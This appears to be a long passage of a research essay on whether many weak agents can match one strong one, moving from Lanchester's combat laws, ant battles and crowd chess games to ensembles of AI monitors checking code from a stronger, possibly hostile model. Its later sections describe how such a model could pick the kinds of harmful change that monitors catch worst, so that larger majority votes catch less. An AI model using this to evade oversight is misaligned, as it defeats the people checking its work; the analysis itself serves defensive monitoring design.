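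Commanders have some choice about when to fight, which is a serious problem for drawing conclusions from any of these records. A commander who expects to lose can often retreat, wait for reinforcements or surrender, so the battle never enters the database. Suppose the square law were exactly true, and small armies fought only when their training or position made up for their numbers. An army outnumbered two to one would fight only if its soldiers were about four times as effective as the enemy's, which would give it roughly even odds. A historian who compared army sizes with results would then find no connection between numbers and victory, even though the small armies had needed better training or position to make up for their size.

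This would also help explain why smaller attackers won 57% of the time, since attackers usually have more control over when and where they fight. The records therefore probably understate the value of numbers. It is hard to tell by how much, because there are no casualty figures for the battles that commanders avoided.

The totals also conceal who was actually fighting whom. As Willard pointed out, a large battle consists of many smaller fights, and these may follow different laws. An example is the Wagon Box Fight of 1867, in which Crazy Horse's warriors attacked a small American force under James Powell that had taken cover behind a ring of wagon boxes. The attackers had 25 times as many men. But as Johnson and MacKay (2015) describe it, few of them could get to the front at once, and anyone who did came under fire from several soldiers. At the point of contact, the smaller force had the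 advantage in numbers. (The soldiers also had new rifles that were quick to reload, so the position wasn't their only advantage.)

### Swordsmen and ants

An experimenter can avoid the problem of commanders' choices by deciding who fights, in what numbers and where. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) first did this in Age of Empires II, a medieval warfare video game. They set a small group of strong units, Teutonic Knights, against growing numbers of weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen. On a featureless map, the Knights could beat up to 50 Swordsmen. On a map where water funnelled the Swordsmen into narrow gaps, nine Knights could beat up to 70.

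The units were the same on both maps, so the terrain must have made the difference. If the open map also had nine Knights, each was a match for about 5.6 Swordsmen there and 7.8 among the obstacles. Under the square law, the open-map result would make each Knight about 31 times as effective as a Swordsman, so nine Knights fighting only duels could hold off about 278 Swordsmen. The actual figure among the obstacles was 70. The water seems to have limited how many Swordsmen could crowd around a Knight, but the battle was still far from a series of duels.

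The game's designers hadn't programmed Lanchester's laws into it, but they had decided how units move and hit each other, so Lymbery and colleagues repeated the experiment with ants. The strong side was always 20 Australian meat ants, large ants that always beat an Argentine ant one-on-one. The weak side was up to 200 Argentine ants, a small invasive species that lives in enormous colonies. Some fights took place in bare plastic containers and others in containers with narrow strips of wood glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died when the strips were there.

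The ant experiment is better evidence about terrain than the historical battles, because the ants had no choice about where to fight and the experimenters changed only the floor. But it measured deaths among the stronger meat ants and didn't establish how many Argentine ants it takes to match one, so it can't by itself show which of the laws applies. The researchers suggest that the effect could help explain why small invasive ants do so well on disturbed land, where there is less debris in the way, though they acknowledge many other possible reasons.

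The biologists Nicola Plowes and Eldridge Adams tested the square law more directly in 2005 by staging battles between groups of fire ants in different ratios and counting the dead. All the ants belonged to one species, so the main difference between the sides was their number. A group's strength grew roughly in proportion to its size, as in the linear law.

A match like this does not show how the animals fight, since duels and unaimed fire both lead to the linear law. Clifton and colleagues (2022) therefore set out to check whether termites' death rates fit the equations and whether their behaviour fits the assumptions behind them.

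Quality can also mean experience. Banded mongooses are among the few mammals whose groups fight lethal battles with each other. According to *Numbers and experience count in mongoose warfare* (2022), a group's advantage depended mainly on how many adult males it had and how old the oldest one was. The benefit of having an older male declined after he reached about 11. These were natural fights, though, so the mongooses may have avoided some battles they would have lost, as commanders do.

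The experiments and the better-documented battles suggest that a larger group's ability to use its numbers depends largely on the terrain. There is no fixed ratio at which numbers make up for quality, either for ants or for armies.

### Will AI favour quantity?

Military planners have to choose between numbers and quality when they buy weapons, and some expect AI to change which is better. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine this choice in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, published by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. They also examine hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. They conclude that the US military should look for ways to use AI that rely on mass and deception, which may require important changes to how it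 operates.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the study's main example. One air force has 300 autonomous fighters that can destroy nine enemy aircraft for every one lost. The other has 950 cheaper drones. Under the square law, the fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left, and any number above 900 would have been enough.

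The figure of nine comes from the end of the Second World War. The study puts the advantage of the Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, over the American P-51D Mustang at about 9 to 1. Three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to cancel this out. According to the study, 9 to 1 is probably about the largest advantage anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent.

AI matters to the argument mainly because it makes aircraft cheaper. An aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat or life support, and its owner can store it for years with only occasional tests instead of paying for constant training flights. The study estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, the 900 drones needed to match 300 fighters would cost about 64% as much as the fighters.

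That saving depends heavily on the square law. Under the linear law, matching the fighters would take 2,700 drones, which would cost nearly twice as much as the fighters. With a quality ratio of nine, quantity is the better buy under the square law if the better aircraft costs more than three times as much, and under the linear law only if it costs more than nine times as much. RAND's cost ratio of 4.7 falls between the two. The comparison may also favor the drones too much, because it uses the price of a crewed J-20, while the fighters in the example, like the drones, have no pilots.

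Evidence from land battles supports the square law so weakly that basing a purchasing plan on it seems risky. Air combat might fit the law better because the sky offers less cover, but the Me 262 example only applies the law to a known advantage and does not test it.

The case for quantity becomes stronger if prices fall much further. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes expendable systems that cost orders of magnitude less than today's purpose-built military equipment and can still do part of a mission. If a drone cost a hundredth as much as a fighter and were still a ninth as effective, it would be the better buy even under the linear law. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) draws on the war in Ukraine and expects production of cheap, accurate weapons to accelerate. It is still unclear how much effectiveness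 falls along with the price.

### Hiding and finding

A large force benefits from the square law only if its members can find targets. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND study concludes that AI may make targets harder to find, because the hiding side can use it too, even though AI can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than any human analyst. The study describes hypothetical "fog of war machines" that would coordinate decoys, send fake radio traffic and time troop movements for the gaps between satellite passes. Giving the other side too many things to look at can be enough, even if the hider's tanks are still visible.

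One of the study's arguments is that combining information from many sensors into a single picture is an NP-hard problem, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This argument seems limited to me, because a finder rarely needs a perfect solution, and approximate methods often work well on hard problems.

The other argument is stronger. Even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it doesn't have, so no amount of analysis will find a hider who keeps the crucial evidence away from every sensor.

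Successful hiding also changes which combat law applies, because the larger side can no longer aim. Extra searchers can restore the advantage of numbers if they look in different places or use different sensors. A thousand searchers looking for a tank will do no better than one if they all study the same satellite image and the tank isn't in it.

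## Can a crowd of weaker players beat one stronger player at chess or Go?

Chess and Go are more like monitoring than battles are, because a player has to work out what a better opponent is planning, just as a monitor has to understand what a stronger model is doing. Extra fighters help in a battle by hitting the enemy and giving it more targets, neither of which is much use in monitoring. Crowds have played several public chess games against much better players and usually lost. Researchers have also run more controlled experiments with teams of Go programs.

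### Crowds against champions

In June 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, began an online game against anyone who wanted to vote. Microsoft, which hosted it, counted more than 50,000 voters from over 75 countries. The voters, known as the World, had 18 hours to choose each move and played the one with the most votes. They could discuss the game on a forum and use chess programs, and four strong teenage players gave them public advice. Kasparov also had human and computer help, and he read the forum during the game. The World resigned after four months and 62 moves.

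The game was much closer than the result suggests, and Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning. In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen credits the World's coordination. One of the advisers, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, collected ideas from the forum and stronger players. She kept a public tree of possible moves and replies so people didn't have to keep rediscovering why a move failed. From the 10th move to the 50th, the World played every move she recommended, even when the other three advisers disagreed. An earlier crowd without such a system had lost easily to the former champion Anatoly Karpov.

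Relying on one coordinator also had a drawback. After the game, Peter Karrer built a database of the positions that could arise in the endgame. It showed that the World could still have drawn after its 50th move but lost the draw with its 54th, which Krush had recommended. Another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had suggested a move that would have kept the draw.

In 2025 about 143,000 people played a single game against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked chess player, by voting on each move. Chess.com predicted in its match notice, *Announcing*, that Carlsen would "almost definitely" win. The voters had 24 hours for each move and advice from five coaches, but the site's rules forbade chess programs. The pieces started in a shuffled order, which made memorised openings less useful. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the game ended in a draw after six and a half weeks.

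The World nearly lost early in the game. According to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, 35% of voters chose a fifth move that would have given away a piece, and that move came within 700 votes of being played.

Voting protects a crowd well against random mistakes, because they are spread over many different moves. Suppose 5,000 people vote, half of them picking at random from 30 legal moves and half splitting evenly between two good ones. Each bad move gets about 83 votes and each good one about 1,330. In the Kasparov game, 2.4% of the votes on one move were for illegal moves, which did no harm. But voting gives no protection against a mistake that looks attractive to most people, and a clever opponent can set up positions where such mistakes are likely. Viswanathan Anand, another former champion, did this in 2024 against 68,969 people. According to The Spectator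 Australia, Anand chose a murky opening and the crowd made a superficial choice that allowed a crushing attack. Green reports in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game* that the game lasted only 24 moves, even though the crowd had four coaches.

The largest crowd lost to the weakest of these opponents. In late 2025, 225,054 people played Levy Rozman, a popular chess teacher and international master, one rank below grandmaster. TarjeiJS reports in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that the crowd's coaches couldn't talk voters out of what one coach called "capturing fever". One of the crowd's best moves, which the coaches had campaigned for, won by 17 votes.

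| Year | Opponent | Size of the crowd | Result for the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | over 50,000 | lost in 62 moves |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | 68,969 | lost in 24 moves |
| 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | about 143,000 | drew in 32 moves |
| 2025 | Levy Rozman | 225,054 | lost in 41 moves |

Four games are too few to say much about the effect of crowd size, and Rozman's following may have included more beginners. It is also unclear how weak these crowds were. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay put Kasparov only 300 to 400 rating points above Krush, and about 150 above Alexander Khalifman, a grandmaster who sent her ideas. By the Elo formula, a player 150 points behind should score about 30%. The slow pace also helped the World, since anyone with a day to think can try moves on a real board and look up old games. The 1999 game is therefore weak evidence that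 50,000 amateurs can nearly match a champion, and better evidence that a few experts can if they pool their analysis and the amateurs follow them.

### Programs that vote

Researchers can choose exactly which programs to put on a team. In *Multi-agent Team Formation*, Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe (2013) had several different Go programs vote on each move. They compared this team with a team of copies of Fuego, one of the strongest Go programs of the time. The copies didn't always agree, because Fuego's search is partly random. The diverse team played 7% better than the copies, and one of the voting rules the researchers proposed improved the diverse team's performance by 12%.

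They explain the result with an example of five programs and four equally common kinds of position. A tick means the program finds the best move.

| Program | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 5 | | | ✓ | ✓ |

The best programs are each right in three positions out of four, and combining copies of the same program doesn't change that. The five programs together are always right, because in each position three of them find the best move.

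A diverse team can beat copies of the strongest program only if some member does better than that program in at least one kind of position. If the strongest program is the best at everything, the weaker ones only dilute its vote. But meeting this condition isn't enough. If a copy of program 2 replaces the equally strong program 5, only two of the five programs find the best move in position 4. The team is then right three times out of four, no better than its best member.

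Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues extended this into a general theory in *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*. In their model, each program has its own somewhat inaccurate estimates of how good the moves are, and it also departs from those estimates at random. Copies of one program share the same estimates, so adding more copies averages out only the randomness. The team still chooses wrong moves in a significant share of positions, however many copies it has. A large enough team of different programs finds the best move in almost every position.

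That second result assumes that the programs make mistakes independently and that each leans towards the right answer. A trap that fools most programs would break this assumption, as the attractive blunders did for the chess crowds. The differences between programs don't have to be large, though. Jiang and colleagues made a diverse team by changing the settings of a single Go program, and the team still significantly outperformed the copies.

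### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004, the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made the broader claim that diverse groups can outperform groups of the best individual performers. They simulated problem solvers looking for high values on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value. Each solver had three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 12. It checked the points that far ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. In a team, the next solver continued from where the last one stopped. Teams of ten randomly chosen solvers did slightly better on average than teams of the ten that had done best alone. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

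Hong and Page also proved that, given a large enough pool of solvers, a random team of the right size beats an equally large team of the best individuals. They assumed that no solver ever makes an answer worse, that none always finds the best answer alone, and that for any answer short of the best, some solver in the population can improve on it.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. Under those assumptions, a large random team always has someone who can improve on the current answer, so it always finds the best one. As the pool grows, the team of the best individuals fills up with copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck. The theorem therefore compares a team that cannot fail with effectively a single solver. This objection seems right about the theorem,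 though it leaves open whether diversity helps in less extreme cases.

Thompson also argued that the random team won the simulation because of its randomness, not its diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the original interpretation in 2019, but that same year Singer, Patrick Grim and colleagues found that the result depends on the problem. When every point's value is random, a solver's skill on one ring barely predicts its skill on the next. On smoother rings, where neighbouring points have similar values, skill carries over and the team of the best solvers can win. Expertise in programming presumably carries over from one piece of code to another, so this is a serious limitation in applying the result to monitors.

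Unlike voters, all the solvers can also see the value of any point they check, so they never disagree about whether a step is an improvement. Marcolino and colleagues point out that Hong and Page's theorems no longer hold when a team must choose its answer by voting.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) apply the idea to AI in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, arguing that developers who hope for scientific breakthroughs should build diverse teams of models rather than a single superintelligent one. They expect such teams to search more widely, and to let some members take risks while others check the evidence. They also expect these teams to take longer to settle on a wrong answer. In the mid-twentieth century, for example, an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers, and most researchers stopped looking. A few continued, and in the 1980s they showed that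 bacteria were responsible.

Developers could get some variety from one model by making its output more random or giving each copy a different role. Singer and Garzino Demo expect models with different training data or designs to make less similar mistakes than copies of one model. A model that criticises its own work will generally still have the gaps in knowledge that caused its mistakes.

Their case is plausible for research, but it rests partly on Hong and Page's theorem, which they take as proof that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on hard enough problems. If Thompson is right, the theorem proves less than that. Failures also matter less in research, where one success can make up for many dead ends, than in monitoring, where a harmful change that every monitor misses may do far more harm than a failed experiment.

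### Trading skill for resources

Games can also show how large an advantage in resources makes up for a lack of skill. In odds chess, the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tried this against Stockfish, a program far better than any human. With a large enough advantage in pieces, an ordinary player can beat Stockfish.

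This probably makes skill look less valuable than it is. Stockfish's developers built it for normal chess, not for games it starts without a queen, while its human opponent could play more or less as usual. Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, specifically to play with missing pieces. These have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight.

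The grandmaster Larry Kaufman has estimated which human players would be evenly matched if the stronger one started without a knight. The last column gives the weaker player's expected score without this handicap, calculated with the Elo formula.

| Stronger player's rating | Weaker player's rating | Gap | Weaker player's expected score in a normal game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 | 3% |
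| 1800 | 1400 | 400 | 9% |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 | 15% |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 | 24% |

An extra knight makes up for a gap three times as large in the first row as in the last. Better players get more out of the extra piece because they are less likely to blunder it away. Even within chess, then, a given amount of material doesn't make up for a fixed amount of skill, because a resource is worth more to a side that has the skill to use it.

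*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) measured a different trade, between the computing power used to train a program and the computing power it uses on each move. The programs played Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. A program with a tenth of its opponent's training could catch up by using about 15 times as much computing power on each move. If the same rate held over a larger gap, a program with a hundredth of the training would need about 15², or 225, times as much.

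A program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games. Jones noticed that this resembles a contest in which each player draws one random number per unit of computing power, and the highest number wins. In that contest, a hundred weak players with one draw each are together an even match for one strong player with a hundred draws, as in Lanchester's linear law.

But this works only if the weak players can tell which of their numbers is the highest. If they submit one of their hundred numbers at random, they win only 1 time in 101. A single program given more time avoids this problem because it collects everything it finds in one search. Separate players have to recognise their best idea, and Krush's tree of moves helped the World do that.

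### Hidden moves and broken rules

In chess, Go and Hex, both sides can see the whole board. The World could misunderstand Kasparov's moves, but it always saw them and knew he was trying to win. A company may not know whether its strong model is working against it, and its monitors may see only some of what the model does. But the monitors' job is easier in one way, because they only need to recognise harmful actions, while the World had to find good moves.

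The rules also bind both players, so Kasparov couldn't move twice in a row or take back a piece. The vote was less secure. On the 59th move, a blunder got the most votes after people cast large numbers of fake ones, and Microsoft had to throw the votes out. A team of monitors likewise needs someone to protect the process that combines their verdicts.

Finally, a chess team can lose a game and start another, but monitors fail to contain a model if they miss even one seriously harmful action. Stopping nine out of ten such actions would not be enough, although a crowd that avoided defeat against Carlsen that often would be exceptionally good.

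## How much does each extra monitor improve detection?

Any number of models can read a file at once, so twenty monitors can all check the same change to a company's code, just as twenty riflemen can all fire at one target. Unlike swordsmen and ants, they don't have to wait for a turn, so in this respect they meet the conditions for the square law more closely than most armies do.

However, monitors gain nothing from spreading the enemy's fire, since the strong model isn't destroying them. They also don't wear it down. If the company holds back the model's first nine changes, the model still writes the tenth as well as it wrote the first. If we applied Lanchester's equations literally, the monitors would suffer no losses, so even one monitor would eventually win as long as it did any damage. This absurd result comes from treating each flag as lasting damage. A flag either ends the contest,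 if the company withdraws the model after a confirmed catch, or does the model no lasting harm.

A false alarm is also more wasteful than a missed shot in battle, which only uses up a bullet. When a monitor flags a harmless change, someone has to review it, and twenty monitors can waste a lot of reviewers' time.

The biggest difference is that the strong model chooses when and where to act. Suppose the monitors catch 99% of nine kinds of harmful change and 10% of a tenth kind. If the strong model picked among the ten at random, the monitors would catch about 90% of its harmful changes. If it knows or guesses which kind they handle badly, they catch 10%. Military commanders also look for weak points, but they usually need to win more than one skirmish. The strong model may need only one success, and it may get many attempts while in use.

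### One flag or several?

The simplest rule is to hold back a change if any monitor flags it. Suppose twenty monitors each catch 20% of harmful changes and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all twenty miss a harmful change is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, so together they catch about 98.8%. The chance that all twenty pass a harmless change is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so they hold back about 18%. With 10,000 changes a year, ten of them harmful, someone would have to review more than 1,800 harmless ones.

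Requiring more flags helps a great deal.

| Rule for holding back a change | Harmful changes caught | Harmless changes held back |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor, working alone | 20% | 1% |
| At least one flag from twenty monitors | 98.8% | 18.2% |
| At least two flags | 93% | 1.7% |
| At least three flags | 79% | 0.1% |
| A majority (eleven or more) | 0.06% | almost none |

If the company reviews only the changes that at least two monitors flag, it catches about nine of the ten harmful changes and has to check about 170 harmless ones. Requiring a majority would catch almost no harmful changes, because each monitor misses most of them and eleven are very unlikely to flag the same one.

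These figures assume that all harmful changes are equally hard to spot and that all harmless ones look equally innocent. If they aren't, the same hit and false-alarm rates can give very different results. For example, if every monitor flags the same fifth of harmful changes, twenty monitors catch no more than one does.

False alarms can cluster too. Suppose 5% of harmless changes look odd, and each monitor flags a fifth of those and no other harmless changes. Each monitor's false-alarm rate is still 1%, but the two-flag rule now holds back nearly 5% of harmless changes instead of 1.7%. Adding monitors can't fix this, because each one flags the odd changes as often as the harmful ones.

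### Averaging the scores

A flag doesn't record a monitor's level of suspicion, so near certainty and mild suspicion may count as the same vote. Monitors could instead give each change a suspicion score, and the company could average the scores and compare the result with a threshold.

Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless changes follow a bell curve, and its scores for harmful changes follow a curve of the same width, centred higher. The distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations, is the monitor's sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"). If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the monitor does no better than chance. If we set the threshold so that 1% of harmless changes exceed it, a monitor with d′ = 0.5 catches about 3% of harmful changes, one with d′ = 2 catches 37%, and one with d′ = 4 catches 95%. The monitors in the table have a hit rate of 20%, which corresponds to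 a d′ of about 1.5.

Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, gives a short derivation of what happens when independent observations are combined. Add up the scores of N equally sensitive monitors. The distance between the centres grows N times, to N·d′. The variance also grows N times, so the standard deviation grows only √N times. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

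d′(group) = N·d′/√N = d′·√N.

Averaging gives the same answer as adding, because it divides both the distance and the standard deviation by N.

The square of a group's sensitivity is the number of monitors times the square of each one's sensitivity, so it takes k² independent weak monitors to match a single monitor that is k times as sensitive. For example, it takes a hundred to match one that is ten times as sensitive. Quality therefore counts for more than numbers in detection. The reverse is true of combat under the square law, where a group's fighting strength is its members' effectiveness times the square of their number, so about three riflemen match an opponent who is ten times as effective.

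The comparison is a little unfair, since a tenfold difference in sensitivity is not equivalent to a tenfold difference in killing rate. A monitor with a d′ of 0.3 barely does better than guessing, and one with a d′ of 3 is good. Even so, monitors clearly benefit less from numbers than riflemen do.

If the monitors differ in sensitivity, the best method weights each monitor's score in proportion to its d′, and the group's squared sensitivity is the sum of the monitors' squared sensitivities. Weights matter when some monitors are much worse than others. Suppose a company has one monitor with d′ = 1.2 and adds five with d′ = 0.3. With the best weights, the group's sensitivity rises to √(1.2² + 5 × 0.3²), or about 1.37. With equal weights, it falls to 2.7/√6, or about 1.10, which is worse than using the first monitor alone.

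### The ceiling that shared errors impose

So far we have assumed that the monitors' errors are independent. In an example from Hays, two aircraft gauges always show the same reading, so the crew learns nothing from the second one. Monitors may partly share this problem. For instance, they might all give overly high suspicion scores to every change written in a certain programming style.

The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the monitors' errors move together. Here it is the correlation between any two monitors' scores among changes of the same kind, harmful or harmless. The variance of the sum now has two parts. Each of the N monitors contributes 1, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ, so the total is N + N(N − 1)ρ. The distance between the centres is still N·d′, and dividing by the standard deviation gives

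d′(group) = d′·√(N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

When ρ = 0, the formula reduces to the square-root rule, and when ρ = 1, the group is no better than one monitor. For values in between, the fraction under the square root approaches 1/ρ as N grows, so the group's sensitivity cannot exceed d′/√ρ. This limit exists because averaging removes the noise particular to each monitor but not the noise they share.

The table shows the sensitivity of groups whose members each have d′ = 0.5.

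| Number of monitors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 4.00 | 1.96 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 2.24 | 1.12 | 0.71 |

With ρ = 0.2, sixteen of the weaker monitors reach a combined d′ of 1.0 and infinitely many reach 1.12, so a single monitor with a d′ of 1.2 beats any number of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the single monitor catches 13% of harmful changes, and infinitely many weaker ones catch 11%. Neither is good enough to contain an untrusted model, but the single monitor costs far less to run.

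The sixteenth monitor adds about 0.064 to the group's sensitivity if the monitors' errors are independent, but less than 0.007 if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.2. A company that already has sixteen monitors would usually gain more from replacing some of them with monitors that make different mistakes than from buying another sixteen of the same kind. Halving ρ raises the highest sensitivity the group can reach by adding monitors by about 41%.

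The fraction N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) is also the number of independent monitors that would do as well as the N correlated ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones in this way, and that the limits on how much information they can provide are often surprisingly low. AI models share errors, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. They warn that this number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

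### Does the formula describe real groups?

Hays tested a version of it that Sorkin and Dai published in 1994, using eight students at the University of Florida. Each student saw nine gauges for about a third of a second and had to judge whether the readings came from a distribution with an average of 4 or one with an average of 5. The students worked alone and in groups of various sizes, where they discussed what they had seen before one of them answered. The readings that different students saw were uncorrelated in some rounds and had a correlation of 0.25 in others.

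As the formula predicts, larger groups of students did better, and groups did worse when their readings were correlated. But the larger the group, the further it fell short of the ideal. Hays considered whether people in large groups put in less effort or had trouble coordinating. A program can average monitors' scores without the problems of a discussion, so monitors might come closer to the formula than students do.

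Disease forecasting is a larger but messier example. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) describes a COVID-19 forecast that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built by combining 28 models. Its error was 0.66 times that of a naive forecast that repeated the latest figure, compared with 0.67 for the best single model and 0.87 for the middle-ranked one. The other 27 models therefore added almost nothing to the best one.

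In a subset of the models that forecast cases, the errors had an average correlation of about 0.60. Averaging 28 equally good, unbiased models that each scored 0.87 would lower the score to about 0.68 if their errors were correlated at that level, and to 0.16 if their errors were independent. The 0.68 is close to the actual 0.66, though this may be partly luck, since the scores come from forecasts of deaths and the correlation from forecasts of cases.

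### A way around the ceiling

The ceiling holds when the monitors are equally sensitive and every pair has the same correlation. Sorkin and Dai's full formula allows their sensitivities to differ. If M is the average sensitivity and V is the variance of the sensitivities across the group, then with the best possible weights

d′(group)² = N·V/(1 − ρ) + N·M²/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The second term levels off at M²/ρ, as before. The first term keeps growing with N as long as V is above zero, so in principle such a group's performance has no upper limit.

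A monitor that cannot detect harmful code can still improve detection if it shares errors with a better monitor, because subtracting its score removes some of those errors, much as headphones use a second microphone to cancel noise. Suppose monitor A has a d′ of 0.5 but also gives higher suspicion scores to any code that deletes files. Monitor B also scores deletions higher but cannot tell harmful changes from harmless ones, so its d′ is zero. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, subtracting 0.8 times B's score from A's removes much of the shared error. The average scores for harmful and harmless changes are still 0.5 apart, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6, so d′ rises to 0.83.

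This is probably hard to exploit in practice. The company has to know each monitor's sensitivity and how the monitors' errors are related, which it can only learn from examples of harmful changes. It may have few real examples, and the strong model's next attempt may not resemble them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) also found that clever weighting did little to improve the accuracy of a panel of nine AI judges. Even with access to the right answers, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

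### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting large groups dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that decides between two options by majority vote. He assumed that one option is correct, that every voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and that the voters' errors are independent. If p is more than one half, the group's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

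If three voters are independent and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the chance that all three or exactly two are right. At p = 0.6 this is 65%, a small improvement on one voter's 60%. With 101 voters it is about 98%. Adding voters makes the majority less accurate if each voter is right less than half the time. At p = 0.4, the majority is right 35% of the time with three voters and about 2% of the time with 101.

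Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, object that the theorem implies that large groups are implausibly accurate. If each voter were right 51% of the time, a majority vote of 100,000 would be wrong about once in eight billion decisions, and no real electorate is that reliable. They blame the assumption that voters err independently. Voters who never speak to each other can still rely on the same evidence and theories. Most economists failed to predict the recession of 2009, for example, because they had the same misleading data about banks and made the same mistaken assumptions.

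Independence is easier to defend if we look at one case at a time, because once we fix the evidence that all voters share, their remaining differences may well be independent. But the voters then have to be right more than half the time on that particular case, and for some cases they won't be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this a fundamental tension, because describing a case more precisely makes independence more plausible but competence less plausible.

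Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the problem with voters who are right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on difficult ones. If half the problems are easy, one voter is right 74% of the time. A group of 101 is right about 71% of the time, and a group of 10,001 about 51%, because it gets nearly every easy problem right and nearly every difficult one wrong. In their version of the theorem, large groups still do better than small ones if easy problems are more common than correspondingly difficult ones. But a very large group is right only on the easy problems, so if 80% are easy, it is right 80% of the time.

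Accuracy may also peak at an intermediate group size. Suppose voters are right 80% of the time on three fifths of cases and 45% of the time on the others. One voter is right 66% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 74% of the time, but accuracy falls towards 60% as the group grows further. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) derived a similar rise and fall in accuracy for repeated answers from a language model.

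Experiments with repeated answers show the same split. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) had two small models answer 198 hard science problems many times. Voting among the answers raised one model's average accuracy from 34% to 37% and the other's from 27% to 31%, because large gains on a few problems outweighed smaller losses on many. Accuracy fell on 57% of the problems for the first model and 66% for the second.

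Another test is closer to monitoring because the model checked whether AI agents had met the requirements of coding tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that for about 80% of requirements, a single check was usually right, and voting brought accuracy close to perfect. For the other 20%, a single check was right 10.5% of the time and a vote of seven was right 2.4% of the time. The researchers sorted the requirements into these two groups using the same runs, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast, but Condorcet's theorem predicts its direction.

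### An opponent who picks the cases

Nobody is trying to fool Dietrich and Spiekermann's economists. Difficult problems turn up at some natural rate, and if that rate is low, a large group does well. But a strong model working against its developers can choose which cases the monitors see, and it has good reason to choose difficult ones.

Suppose there are two kinds of harmful change, and 90% of possible harmful changes are of the first kind. Each monitor recognises 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second. If the strong model chose at random, a majority vote of 101 independent monitors would catch about 88% of its harmful changes. If it always chose the second kind, a single monitor would catch 40%, but the majority vote would catch only about 2%. The hundred extra monitors would then make the company much less safe, even though tests on randomly chosen changes would indicate that they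 made it safer.

A monitor's chance of judging such changes correctly can easily fall below one half. A monitor that cannot follow a piece of code has to judge it by how it looks, and harmful code may look tidier than most. Ordinary bugs are unlikely to mislead a monitor this way often, because they aren't designed to look good, so its record on them is weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent.

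The company doesn't have to use a majority vote, though. In the example, it could hold back every change that at least 31 of the 101 monitors flag. It would then catch about 98% of the second kind as well. If each monitor flags 20% of harmless changes, the company would hold back less than 1% of those. With independent errors and enough monitors, almost any difference between the flag rates for harmful and harmless changes is enough to tell them apart, as long as the threshold lies between the two rates. This works even if each monitor misses more than half of the harmful changes.

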